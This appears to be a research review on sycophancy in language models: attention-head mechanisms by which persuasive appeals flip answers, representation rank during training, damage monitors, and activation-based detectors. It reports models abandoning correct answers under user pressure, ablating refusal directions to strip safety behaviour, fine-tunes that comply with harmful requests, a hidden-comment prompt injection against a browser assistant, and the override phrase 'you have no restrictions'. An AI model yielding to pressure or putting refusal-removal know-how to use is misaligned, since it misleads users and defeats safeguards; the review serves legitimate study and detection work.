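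Citing evidence for a wrong answer worked about as well as simply repeating it. Across this test and a safety test, the seven open models gave up 76.0% of their correct answers when the user merely repeated the wrong one, and 74.0% when the user cited evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) likewise finds that, in a single turn, plainly stating the wrong answer sways multimodal reasoning models more than appealing to authority or to what other people think.

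Newer models vary widely in how often they give way to an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option, without any user expressing disagreement. Depending on the model, they abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. All seven ran with their reasoning modes switched off, which may have made them easier to sway.

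Such rates can hide very different behaviour. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven frontier models about 760,000 times and compared each replay with a copy that lacked only the user's objection. On arithmetic problems, objections often made Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalculate. It showed written working in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70–91% under four of the six civil objections. At least 84% of those recalculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave way without recalculating. When the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, 98% of its replies without visible working switched sides. Sonnet seems to deliberate before changing its answer, whereas Haiku seems to yield, although written working is imperfect evidence of either.

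### How an appeal redirects the answer

Sun and colleagues tested four models on 489 factual questions with four options each, and wrote every prompt in two versions. The persuasive version contained one of nine appeals for a wrong option, and the clean version had a neutral sentence in its place. The instructions told the models to put accuracy above agreement. Even so, the appeals succeeded in 34–63% of the cases where the model had answered the clean version correctly, depending on the model.

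To find where the appeals took effect, Sun and colleagues ran a persuasive prompt but replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output from the clean run. They then measured how much probability returned to the correct option. In Llama 3 8B, one of the model's 1,024 heads, in layer 17, restored 47.3 percentage points on average. The next best restored 12.0. Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 7B also had one dominant head each, and Qwen3 4B had two. They call these decision heads.

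They then pooled clean and persuasive runs and looked for the directions in which a decision head's output varies most. In the Llama model, three directions held 84.54% of the variance and the fourth held 1.88%. This measures the output of one head, not the dimension of the whole residual stream. The participation ratio calculated from the published shares is about 3.9, and the effective rank is 6 or 7. In the other three models, the top three directions held 70–81% of the variance.

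Within these three dimensions, the clean outputs cluster near the corners of the tetrahedron that encodes the four options. The output stays at the corner for the correct option when an appeal fails, and jumps to the corner for the option the appeal promoted when it succeeds. The corners don't move, so a persuaded output looks much like the output for a question that the model would have answered that way anyway.

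These three dimensions matter causally. Replacing only the part of the head's output that lies within them restored 50.4 points of probability in Llama, slightly more than replacing the whole output. Replacing only the rest of the output had almost no effect.

A decision head could produce the wrong answer because it attends to the wrong option or because it garbles what it copies. To distinguish these causes, Sun and colleagues restored only the head's attention weights from the clean run and left the copied content alone. This recovered 42.1 of the 47.3 points, so persuasion mainly changes which option the head attends to.

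A single number for each option largely determines where it looks. An attention score normally depends on many features of two activations, but Sun and colleagues found that one direction on each side gives a fair approximation:

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q^\top r_q)\,(u_q^\top W u_k)\,(u_k^\top r_j)$$

Here $r_q$ is the activation of the final token, $r_j$ is the activation of a token in option $j$, $W$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, and $u_q$ and $u_k$ are the two fitted directions. If we ignore how the model encodes position, the first two factors are the same for every option, so the third factor, called the routing feature, determines which option receives the most attention.

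For example, suppose the first two factors multiply to 3, and the routing feature is 1 for option A and 0.5 for option B. The scores are 3 and 1.5, so between these two options, A receives 82% of the attention and B 18%. If an appeal raises the feature to 1.5 for B, the scores become 3 and 4.5, and the percentages swap. The head now copies B instead of A, but its attention is as concentrated as before.

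Sun and colleagues tested the routing feature by erasing it from all tokens and then setting it high on one chosen option. The models picked that option 56–90% of the time, against 25% by chance, and random directions had no such effect. The researchers traced the feature back to earlier heads that read keywords in the appeal, such as the name of the promoted answer. The evidence for this link is less complete, because transplanting the outputs of eight of these heads between prompts with and without the name produced only 12–72% of the difference in the correct answer's probability, depending on the model and the direction of the transplant.

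Sun and colleagues also designed a repair based on this mechanism. For each decision head, they trained a rank-two correction that changes how much attention each token attracts. On new questions, accuracy under persuasion rose from 53.7% to 75.1% in Llama and from 48.8% to 90.1% in OLMo, while all four models kept at least 95% of their decisions on clean prompts. Reversing the sign of the correction lowered accuracy under persuasion to 22.2% in Llama and 7.1% in OLMo. The two corrections have the same rank and size, so counting the directions they use would not show which one made the models easier to persuade.

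### Why the spread may not change

When a model gives way on a single question, its last-token activation is a single point, which has no spread. The token cloud of the prompt does have a spread, but the jump changes one head's contribution to one token out of perhaps hundreds, and the routing feature shifts along a single direction. The words of the appeal probably change the cloud more than giving way does, and they would be in the prompt even if the model had resisted.

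The spread of activations across several questions can change without any one activation becoming simpler. For example, the four corners could be at A = (1, 1, 1), B = (1, −1, −1), C = (−1, 1, −1) and D = (−1, −1, 1). If a model answers four questions with A, B, C and D respectively, its outputs have a variance of 1 in each of three directions, so their effective rank is 3. If someone then persuades the model to answer B every time, all four outputs sit at the same corner. No variance remains, so the centred effective rank is undefined, and the uncentred effective rank falls from 3 to 1.

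Each output is still a vector of length √3 at one corner of the tetrahedron, as it was before. The question whose answer was B all along has not changed at all. The loss of diversity belongs to the set, and a different choice of promoted answers could leave diversity unchanged or raise it:

| Answers before | Answers after | Uncentred effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B, B, B, B | falls from 3 to 1 |
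| A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A | stays at 3 |
| B, B, B, B | A, B, C, D | rises from 1 to 3 |

Sun and colleagues' experiments are closest to the middle row. They randomised the option order, so the promoted answers should have been spread over all four letters, and output diversity across questions should hardly have fallen.

Even a persuader who always promotes B would lower the centred effective rank only slightly if some appeals fail. If the four answers are equally common at first and the appeals change half of the non-B answers to B, the variances become 1.25, 0.5 and 0.5, and the centred effective rank drops from 3 to 2.70. In a whole activation, the many directions unrelated to the choice of letter would make the drop even smaller.

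The jump may also be less sharp than it appears. For their patching tests, Sun and colleagues kept only cases where the chosen option led all others by at least 10 percentage points, both with and without the appeal. This excludes near ties, where a model might be halfway between two answers. The models also had to reply with one letter and no reasoning. In reasoning models, *Sycophantic Anchors* could use the activation at the end of each sentence to estimate how strongly the model leaned toward the user's wrong answer at that point. This suggests that giving way can be a matter of degree while the model is still reasoning.

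### Whether copying an option was ever deliberation

The decision heads don't deliberate even without persuasion, since they copy an option either way. If there is deliberation in these tasks, it must happen mostly in earlier layers, where the model sets the routing feature for each option. With or without persuasion, the model compares four values and takes the largest, so it considers all four options in a minimal sense, but the persuasive appeal changes what determines those values.

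A good reason can change a model's answer through the same heads. Sun and colleagues tested this with pairs of passages, where the first leaves a question undecidable and the second adds facts that settle it. They copied a head's output from the run with the facts into the run without them. Copying the decision head's output made the model give the supported answer in 44.6% of 500 pairs in Llama and 47.4% in Gemma. No other head in either model had a larger effect. The effect was much weaker in Qwen, where the better of the two heads changed 6.0% of the answers. A jump between corners can therefore result from manipulation or from a proper response to evidence.

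*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) offers a way to separate the two. A model that is not sycophantic should give the same answer when someone adds a show of authority to the same evidence, and should respond when the evidence changes. Checking either condition requires comparing prompts. Measuring the diversity of one set of activations is not enough, because a model could pass through the same states for a good reason or a bad one.

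It is also unclear how much information about the right answer a persuaded model retains. Sun and colleagues trained probes on prompts where persuasion had succeeded, to distinguish the tokens of the correct option from those of the promoted one. The probes were 81–90% accurate on new questions. The model may still represent which answer is correct, but a probe could be just as accurate by detecting which option the prompt promoted.

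### Beyond multiple choice

A tetrahedron fits questions with four fixed options, but most conversations have no such list. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested whether a similar mechanism operates in other formats. They compared factual questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In a third version, they swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter without adding a user opinion.

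In Llama 3.1 8B, the letter swap affected the final token only from layer 17 onward, where the model retrieves its answer. The opinion began to affect it around layer 12. Chen and colleagues traced this early signal to a small set of "opinion heads". Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In two other models, the signal was spread over more heads.

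Eight of the ten most influential opinion heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words instead of choosing a letter, and eight were the same when the user objected in a second turn. This is the best evidence that the multiple-choice results generalise. But the trivia test measured only the first token of a short answer, which is still far from an open-ended discussion.

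Pushback works differently when the user doesn't suggest another answer. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten heads. Several of the other heads strongly encoded the model's original answer after the objection, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Suppressing that answer when the user hasn't offered another might leave more options open for a while, so this kind of pushback could affect diversity differently from a stated opinion.

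The behaviour of larger models fits this distinction. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between how far ten models moved under a contrary opinion and how far they moved under a bare challenge, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points under a fairly confident opinion and only 4.7 under a mild challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 points under the opinion and 21.7 under the challenge. Those models are closed, so outsiders cannot check whether they use separate heads for the two kinds of pressure.

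Other work also suggests that giving way is not a single internal state. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier that read only the models' text identified the mode with 57.8% accuracy, but the activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. Some of that separation could come from differences between the situations. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no single direction for giving way that experimenters could use to steer the models. Those models abandoned about 42% and 43% of their correct answers under pushback. If neither the heads nor the directions are shared, there is little reason to expect one characteristic change in diversity.

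### Longer conversations

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to predict, after each turn of a dialogue, whether the persuasion would succeed. The probes predicted best around the middle of conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, and in the last turn or two of dialogues written by language models.

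However, Llama was only reading these dialogues, and nobody was trying to persuade it. The probes show that a model can represent someone else being persuaded, but not what changes inside the model when it gives way itself. They also respond to tone. In one conversation, the estimated chance of success dropped when the person refused to donate, then rose again when the two parted with "Have a nice day!".

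*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that takes part in the conversation, or at least processes it as its own. The researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI system gradually comes to claim it is conscious, as if Gemma had written the system's replies.

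Answers about consciousness switched sides of the direction, so the claim to have experiences now counted as factual, while answers to general science questions stayed on their usual sides. Gemma's accuracy on the consciousness questions, by the experimenters' standard, fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, but on general facts it fell only from 99.0% to 95.0%. When the script had two models argue opposite sides, the representation flipped each time the speaker changed. A story about a conscious AI, clearly presented as fiction, had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that Gemma is playing a role rather than changing a belief.

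A measure of spread would not detect this kind of change. Suppose the factual answers score 2 along the direction and the non-factual ones −2, in equal numbers, so the variance is 4. If every score changes sign, the variance is still 4, although the model now represents each question the opposite way. Diversity could still have changed in other directions, which Lampinen and colleagues did not measure.

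## Steering through training: when rank falls and when it rises

If training a model toward certain answers made its activations less diverse, the change would last, and researchers could look for it by comparing the model before and after training. But diversity also rises and falls during ordinary language training.

### Effective rank during pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured versions of the open models OLMo-2 and Pythia saved at many points during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of a large collection of text. They ran each version on 15,000 web texts and collected the last layer's activations at the final token of each text. They call their statistic RankMe, but it is effective rank in the usual sense because their formula uses the eigenvalues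 of the covariance.

Effective rank went through the same three phases in both families of models. It fell sharply at the start, while the learning rate (which sets the size of each change to the weights) was still rising. The rank then grew two- to threefold before falling again. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2 7B mostly repeated itself, for example by describing a sky as "dark, dark, dark". Low diversity this early probably means only that the model has not learned much yet.

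The Pythia models improved during the long later fall in effective rank. While effective rank was growing, their predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Most of their gains on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came afterwards, as effective rank fell. On SciQ, a science test, accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank across saved versions of the same model (−0.62 to −0.89). Both accuracy and effective rank change as training goes on, so these correlations don't show that compression made the models better.

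The rise and fall seem to come from the training method. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a simple linear model under two conditions that real language models also meet: some tokens were much more common than others, and the activations had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. The model first learned to separate the common tokens. When it later had to separate the rare ones, it had no unused directions left and reused the dominant ones, which lowered the effective rank. If either condition was missing, effective rank only rose and levelled off.

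Removing the ten directions with the most variance from OLMo-2 7B also had little effect on its SciQ accuracy, which fell from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Effective rank depends heavily on these high-variance directions, so it could change substantially with little effect on what the model can do.

### Effective rank during post-training

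Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked effective rank through the three stages of post-training for Tülu 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Effective rank rose steadily during the first two stages. These were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Effective rank then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones.

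If anything, this is the reverse of what the claim about steering predicts. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to reproduce given answers, whether or not it would have had reasons for them. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers, which is about as close as training gets to rewarding answers on their merits.

However, the fall in rank during reinforcement learning accompanied a narrower range of solutions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, on competition mathematics. A problem that the model solves in only one of 512 samples scores 3% at $k=16$ and 50% at $k=256$, so rare successes count for more when $k$ is large. After reinforcement learning, the model did better at $k=16$ but worse at $k=256$. It had become more reliable overall but had lost some solutions it used to find occasionally,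 which is at least similar to considering fewer possible answers. The researchers describe their findings as primarily correlational, and they could not repeat the training with other random seeds.

Repeating training runs matters because two runs of the same recipe can differ considerably. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) recorded which learned features tend to be active together in Qwen3-1.7B and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They measured the distance between two models as the fraction of their combined links that appeared in only one of them. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model 0.057–0.061 from its base, but two fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.034–0.038 apart. The shift from DPO was about as large as the difference between its reruns, and a light form of reinforcement learning had no detectable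 effect. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning moves structures associated with behaviour further from the base model than reinforcement learning does.

Chen, Le and colleagues also show that a property of the base model can easily be mistaken for narrowing caused by training. Before reinforcement learning, the top 1% of active features already received 42.7% of the links' total weight, and the weight was just as concentrated afterwards.

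### Information that a model keeps but stops using

Even a real fall in rank can occur without any loss of information. If training shrinks the running example, with variances of 4, 2 and 1, to a tenth of its width along the two smaller directions, the variances become 4, 0.02 and 0.01, and effective rank drops from 2.60 to 1.05. If the next layer then multiplies those two directions by ten, the model computes exactly what it did before. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the layers that read the activations can undo any invertible rescaling of them. Normalisation steps in real models prevent most such rescalings from being undone exactly. Still, the proof means that a spectrum alone cannot identify a loss of information.

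They then trained small transformers on sequences in which the reward depended on one hidden variable but not on a second. Because they knew exactly how the sequences were generated, they could check separately whether the activations still encoded the second variable and whether the model's decisions still responded to it. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of the second variable relevant to the next token was 98% as decodable as before, but the decisions responded to the variable only 15% as strongly.

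This is close to what the claim means by lost deliberation, because the model still represents a consideration that no longer influences its choice. The variable's share of the variance also fell, to 13% of its original value. But the share also fell in many runs where decisions still used the variable, so the fall alone would not have shown whether decisions had stopped using it. In 153 of the 172 runs where the share fell below a tenth of its original value, the variable remained at least 90% as decodable as before.

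The less variance the variable retained, the more training a new readout needed to use it. When its variance had fallen two-hundredfold, the readout learned no faster than it would have from an untrained network, even though the information was still there.

Results were similar in larger models. Li, Zheng and colleagues compared three Qwen models with their post-trained versions on artificial token sequences. Effective rank in the later half of the network was 12–19% lower after post-training, but information about the hidden process could be decoded about as well as before. They also trained two of the base models with reinforcement learning in which the reward depended only on the category of the letter the model chose. The models' preferences between equally rewarded letters became ten to twenty times stronger without a penalty for departing from the base model, but returned to their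 original strength with one. Effective rank fell in every run, so it did not distinguish models with distorted preferences from models with intact ones.

### Training damage that raises rank

Rank can also rise when training goes badly wrong. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with answers, under four conditions with three runs each. The first used ordinary settings, the second raised the learning rate fifteenfold and skipped the usual warm-up, the third cycled through the same eight examples, and the fourth used only one category of question. After 1,000 steps, Wang measured the last-layer activations of all tokens in a set of held-out Dolly texts, with per-token normalisation.

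| Training condition | Held-out loss | Effective rank | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.530 | 174.8 | 812.6 |
| Learning rate too high | 3.153 | 183.2 | lower by 3.6 standard deviations |
| Eight examples repeated | 4.429 | 329.2 | 877.9 |
| One category of question | 2.586 | 179.4 | 816.4 |

Repeating eight examples raised the held-out loss (the average surprisal) by 75% relative to ordinary training. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token was therefore about 1.2% instead of 8%. But effective rank was nearly twice as high, and centred RankMe was also higher, so treating high rank as a sign of health would have led to choosing the worst model.

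The excessive learning rate also damaged the model, but it lowered centred RankMe. Effective rank was slightly higher, though the difference was within the variation between runs. Training on one category of question is perhaps the closest of the four conditions to steering, because it confined the model to one kind of task. It barely affected the loss, and both measures of diversity rose slightly.

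Even ordinary fine-tuning does not change effective rank consistently. Ordinary training on Dolly lowered it by 9% from the unmodified model's 192.2, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised it in Tülu. The models and training data differed, and Wang measured all tokens while Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured only last tokens, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

The rise under repetition came from a redistribution of variance. The variance along the largest direction fell from 84.79 to 74.53 while the total rose from 649.6 to 820.3, so the largest direction's share dropped from 13.1% to 9.1%. Normalisation fixes every activation's squared length at 1,024, so the total variance and the squared length of the mean add up to 1,024. As the variance rose, the squared length of the mean therefore fell from about 374 to 204. The tokens' activations had less in common, and their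 differences were spread more evenly over many directions. Wang observed this redistribution but did not establish why it happens.

### A monitor for rises and falls

Because damage can move rank in either direction, Wang built a monitor that watches for both. Three runs trained normally for 300 steps, and each then split into a healthy branch and three damaged ones. Two used the excessive learning rate and the repeated examples. The third switched to school mathematics problems at eight times the ordinary learning rate. The monitor recorded five statistics every 10 steps and kept a running total for each direction of change. For a rise, the total after measurement $t$ is

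$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

where $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the statistic exceeds its healthy average. If a statistic stays two standard deviations too high, the total grows by 1.5 at every measurement, while a brief fluctuation soon drains away. The monitor raises an alarm when any total passes its threshold. Wang set the thresholds for each run using only the healthy branches of the other two.

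The monitor detected all nine damaged branches within 10–60 steps. A version that checked only for a fall in centred RankMe would have missed the repeated examples in all three runs. The type of alarm also partly indicated the cause, because repetition raised centred RankMe while the other two kinds of damage typically lowered it first.

However, the monitor was little use as an early warning. The held-out loss crossed its own threshold within 10–30 steps, and the monitor was faster in only one of the nine branches, by a single 10-step interval. The monitor also raised false alarms on all three held-out healthy branches, after 60, 450 and 460 steps. Wang had fixed this procedure in advance. When Wang later measured each branch relative to its own starting point, two of the three false alarms remained.

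Two healthy runs are probably too few to set reliable thresholds. The monitor runs ten tests at once, so to guarantee an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5%, Wang's method requires each test to raise a false alarm in at most 0.5% of healthy runs, a rate too low to establish from two runs. Healthy runs also differed from one another more than any single run varied over time.

Another problem is that the alarm went off for the branch trained on mathematics, even though many people would accept the trade-off that training produced. It lowered the branch's loss on mathematics from 1.40 to 1.10, as intended, but raised its loss on Dolly text from 2.58 to about 2.98.

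All these results come from one small model, and the large rise in rank comes from one kind of damage. They also show the effects of damage rather than manipulation, since nobody was trying to push the model toward a chosen answer on the held-out texts. A well-made manipulation might leave ordinary text prediction intact, and we don't know whether rank would change in that case.

### The rank of a change and the rank of the activations

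Studies of training often report low rank, but this may be the rank of the change rather than of the activations. Suppose training doubles the spread of the running example along one direction. This change has rank one because it adds a multiple of the same vector to every activation. If the variance along that direction was 4, it becomes 16, and effective rank falls from 2.60 to 1.71. If it was 1, it becomes 4, and effective rank rises from 2.60 to 2.87. The change has the same rank in both cases, so its rank cannot show whether the activations became more or less diverse.

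Post-training can change a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing the singular values of its weight matrices. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared these values before and after each stage in 12 post-training sequences. The cosine similarity was above 0.9999 every time, although this measure would miss a uniform scaling of all the values. They then removed the part of each update that rescales the original singular values and kept the parts that connect inputs to different outputs. In 24 of the 25 stages that had clearly improved the model's mathematics, the model with the reduced update scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one.

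In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured the rank of the change in activations between a base model and the version trained to be a safe assistant. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the base model's last-token activation from the trained version's, then counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the total squared length of these differences. Nakamura calls this count effective rank, though it is not the exponential of an entropy.

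The obvious way to make this comparison has a flaw. Assistants normally receive their input in a chat template, which adds markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends, while base models receive plain text. The difference between their activations then includes the effect of the markers. Giving both models the same template reduced the number of directions by a factor of 2.0–3.9:

| Model | Directions, different formats | Directions, same template | Same template, centred |
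|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 12 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 17 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 16 | 80 |

Formatting could also distort comparisons of how diverse the activations themselves are, because a template adds tokens to the set being measured and usually changes which token is last.

Here, centring instead raises the count to 76–80. The change therefore looks low-rank mainly because training moved the activations for all these prompts in roughly the same direction. Such a shift, like a steering vector, leaves centred diversity unchanged. Low rank is also not specific to safety training, since the differences for unrelated concepts, such as English versus French text, needed only about two to three times as many directions.

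Some of these directions control refusals. Removing the three largest from the assistant's activations, across a band of middle layers, lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left the rate at 94–99%. But a direction's size is a poor guide to its importance. In Llama, removing the second-largest direction alone did not lower the refusal rate, and removing the five largest left it at 92%, higher than after removing the three largest.

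To find a direction specific to safety, Nakamura also subtracted the average change on 200 harmless questions. The main direction of the result had an average cosine of 0.50–0.86 with the refusal direction, which is the difference between the assistant's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Without this subtraction, the cosine was 0.18–0.39. The subtraction itself produces some of the agreement, because the average of the result equals the refusal direction minus the same difference in the base model.

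### Detecting removed safety training

People also modify open models to remove their safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, a study from Google, tried to detect this from activations without testing the model's answers. The method uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a request for help building an explosive device and one for help building a birdhouse. It projects the last-token activations onto the direction between the two group averages and computes

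$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average projections of the harmful and harmless prompts and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within each group.

Messenger tested 14 models. Six of the seven ordinary assistants had separations of 4.5–8.4, while two base models and two versions fine-tuned without refusals had separations of 0.5–1.4. To test the method on unfamiliar models, Messenger set the thresholds on 13 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each model. The method classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%), but with so few models, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%. Models with larger separations also tended to comply with harmful requests less often, but the correlation was moderate ($r=-0.546$, $p=0.043$), and the rank correlation was not significant ($\rho=-0.423$,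 $p=0.13$).

Some of the errors may reflect misleading labels. The method flagged a Mistral 7B assistant as having no safety training. Its developers had released it as an ordinary assistant, but it complied with 95% of the harmful requests. Other errors were real failures. After someone edited Gemma 2 9B to remove its refusals, it complied with every harmful request, but its separation fell only from 4.66 to 4.54. Comparing its refusal direction with the original model's did reveal the edit. Neither test caught DarkIdol, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Its separation was 5.45 and its refusal direction was largely intact.

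Separation and diversity are different measures, and effective rank could rise when the separation between harmful and harmless prompts falls. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half harmless, and their activations vary along 100 directions, one of which separates the two groups. The variance is 1 along each of the other 99 directions, and also 1 within each group along the separating direction. With the original Llama 3.1 8B assistant's separation of 5.67, the total variance along the separating direction is about 9 and the effective rank is about 90. With a separation of 1.38, as in one of the versions fine-tuned without refusals, that variance is about 1.5 and the effective rank is almost 100. In this example, removing the safety training makes the activations more diverse because they vary less along a single direction.

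## Whether the signal is specific enough for a detector

Even if steering reliably lowered diversity, a detector could rely on the drop only if ordinary inputs rarely caused one as large. But ordinary inputs vary in length, topic, source, repetition, formatting and predictability, and most of these affect diversity even without steering.

### Ordinary causes of high and low diversity

Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, tested how well plain features of a text predict its local dimension. They ran excerpts of up to 100 tokens through Pythia 6.9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Apertus 8B, and estimated the dimension around each excerpt's last-token activation from its 1,000 nearest neighbours in a reference set of 15,000. In the middle layers, 46 features, such as the number of tokens and the share of nouns, accounted for 44–55% of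 the variance in this dimension.

Correcting for all 46 features would therefore help a detector only partly. The remaining standard deviation would be $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the original, or 67–75% of it, so a fall in diversity caused by steering would still have to stand out from most of the original noise.

Length matters most in the early layers. The number of tokens was the best predictor of dimension at layer 2 in all three models. Longer excerpts had a higher dimension, probably because the last token's representation summarised more text. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) reports that dimension in Pythia models rises with sequence length but levels off at around 11 words. For token clouds, length matters well beyond 11 words, because every extra token adds a point to the set.

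The dimension of a token cloud also depends on the text's topic and source. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) estimated this dimension with a method based on persistent homology, excluding texts under 150 tokens because short texts gave unstable estimates. In Gemma 2 2B, scientific texts averaged 7.5–8, news and encyclopedia articles 8–9, and essays and fiction 9–10.5. The estimate could therefore fall by two or three when an assistant moves from a short story to a medical abstract, without any manipulation.

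Scientific prose probably has a low dimension because it keeps repeating its terms. Pedashenko and colleagues found a lower dimension in texts whose sentences shared more words. Destroying a text's meaning hardly changed the dimension if the pattern of repetition stayed the same. An attacker who knew that a detector looked for low diversity could probably offset the drop in diversity by adding a paragraph of varied prose.

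Formatting may matter less. In multiple-choice prompts, *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) finds that rewording the prompt or reordering the options barely changes the curve of effective rank across layers, with correlations above 0.999. But correlation compares only the shapes of the curves, so it would still be 1 if a format lowered effective rank by 10% at every layer. Chat templates could also have a larger effect than rewording.

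The evidence on whether the model's confidence affects dimension is mixed. Domenichelli and colleagues found correlations of 0.16–0.49 in the middle layers between local dimension and perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal. Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no relation between dimension and predictability after controlling for length. Length cannot fully explain the positive correlations in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, because that study cut every text to 1,024 tokens. Confidence probably has a modest effect. When Domenichelli and colleagues predicted dimension from perplexity alone, they did no better than guessing the average.

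### Controls that could isolate steering

Suppose an experimenter finds that diversity falls when a browser assistant obeys a comment hidden in a web page, as in the attack on Comet. Four comparisons would help show why:

| Control | What it shares with the successful attack | What an equally large fall would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The user types the same order into the chat | The task and its wording | The fall comes from doing the task, whoever ordered it |
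| The page contains the order, but the assistant does not follow it | The inserted text | The fall comes from reading the order |
| The page contains a harmless comment of equal length | The amount and position of added text | The fall comes from the extra text |
| The page contains true evidence that should change the answer | A changed answer | The fall comes from changing an answer, even for a good reason |

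In a made-up example, effective rank might fall by 12 when the attack succeeds, by 10 when the user gives the same order, and by 7 when the comment is harmless. Then only 2 of the 12-point drop could be due to the order coming from the wrong person.

A detector may have the most trouble distinguishing steering from a legitimate instruction. *The System Prompt Illusion* compares activations with and without each of 20 system prompts, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the tokens' activations are arranged in the same way. A layer counted as altered if its score fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona altered 50% of the layers on average and formatting instructions altered 45%, but safety instructions altered only 7%. Prompt length did not explain the difference.

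Restrictive safety instructions and permissive ones, such as "you have no restrictions", had almost the same profile across layers, with a correlation of 0.997. A harmless request to talk like a Shakespearean actor can change the geometry far more than an attempt to remove a model's restrictions. The similarity score does not measure diversity, but a detector based on the size of the geometric change would flag the harmless request and miss the attempt to remove restrictions.

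Some of these changes might not affect diversity. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* finds that simple maps capture much of what a prompt does to the activations. The simplest maps in the paper are shifts and rotations with uniform scaling, which leave centred effective rank unchanged.

Distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones is also difficult. The fairest comparison uses a prompt that the model obeys on some attempts and resists on others, because the wording is the same in both cases. But the prompt's activations are also the same, so a detector that reads only the prompt can't predict which attempts will succeed. It would have to read the generated text as well.

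Matched prompts can separate some of the other causes. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and pairs that share a framing but differ in goal. One prompt, for example, puts a request for help cheating in online exams into a movie script. A study of steering could similarly vary who gives an order while keeping its content fixed. The separation would be imperfect because some combinations of speaker and order are unnatural. Farzam and colleagues describe the same problem with goals and framings, and their method deliberately allows some overlap between the two.

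Any test of the signal on persuasion needs a control in which the model is given true evidence, because Sun and colleagues found that good reasons can change an answer through the same attention heads as manipulative appeals. If diversity falls equally in both cases, a detector based on it would penalise the model for learning from true evidence.

### Why activation detectors fail on new data

Probes trained to recognise malicious prompts show how misleading a test without such controls can be. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven models to distinguish a collection of malicious prompts from a collection of harmless ones. On new prompts from the same collections, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On two collections of malicious prompts not used in training, it was 56–99 percentage points lower. One probe on Gemma 3 27B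 caught none of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

Accuracy on an unfamiliar collection of harmless instructions fell by only 4–21 percentage points. The probes evidently labelled most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, which is dangerous in a security tool because it lets malicious prompts through. The models had the information needed to do better, since three of them correctly classified 96.5–99.8% of the malicious prompts in two collections when asked directly.

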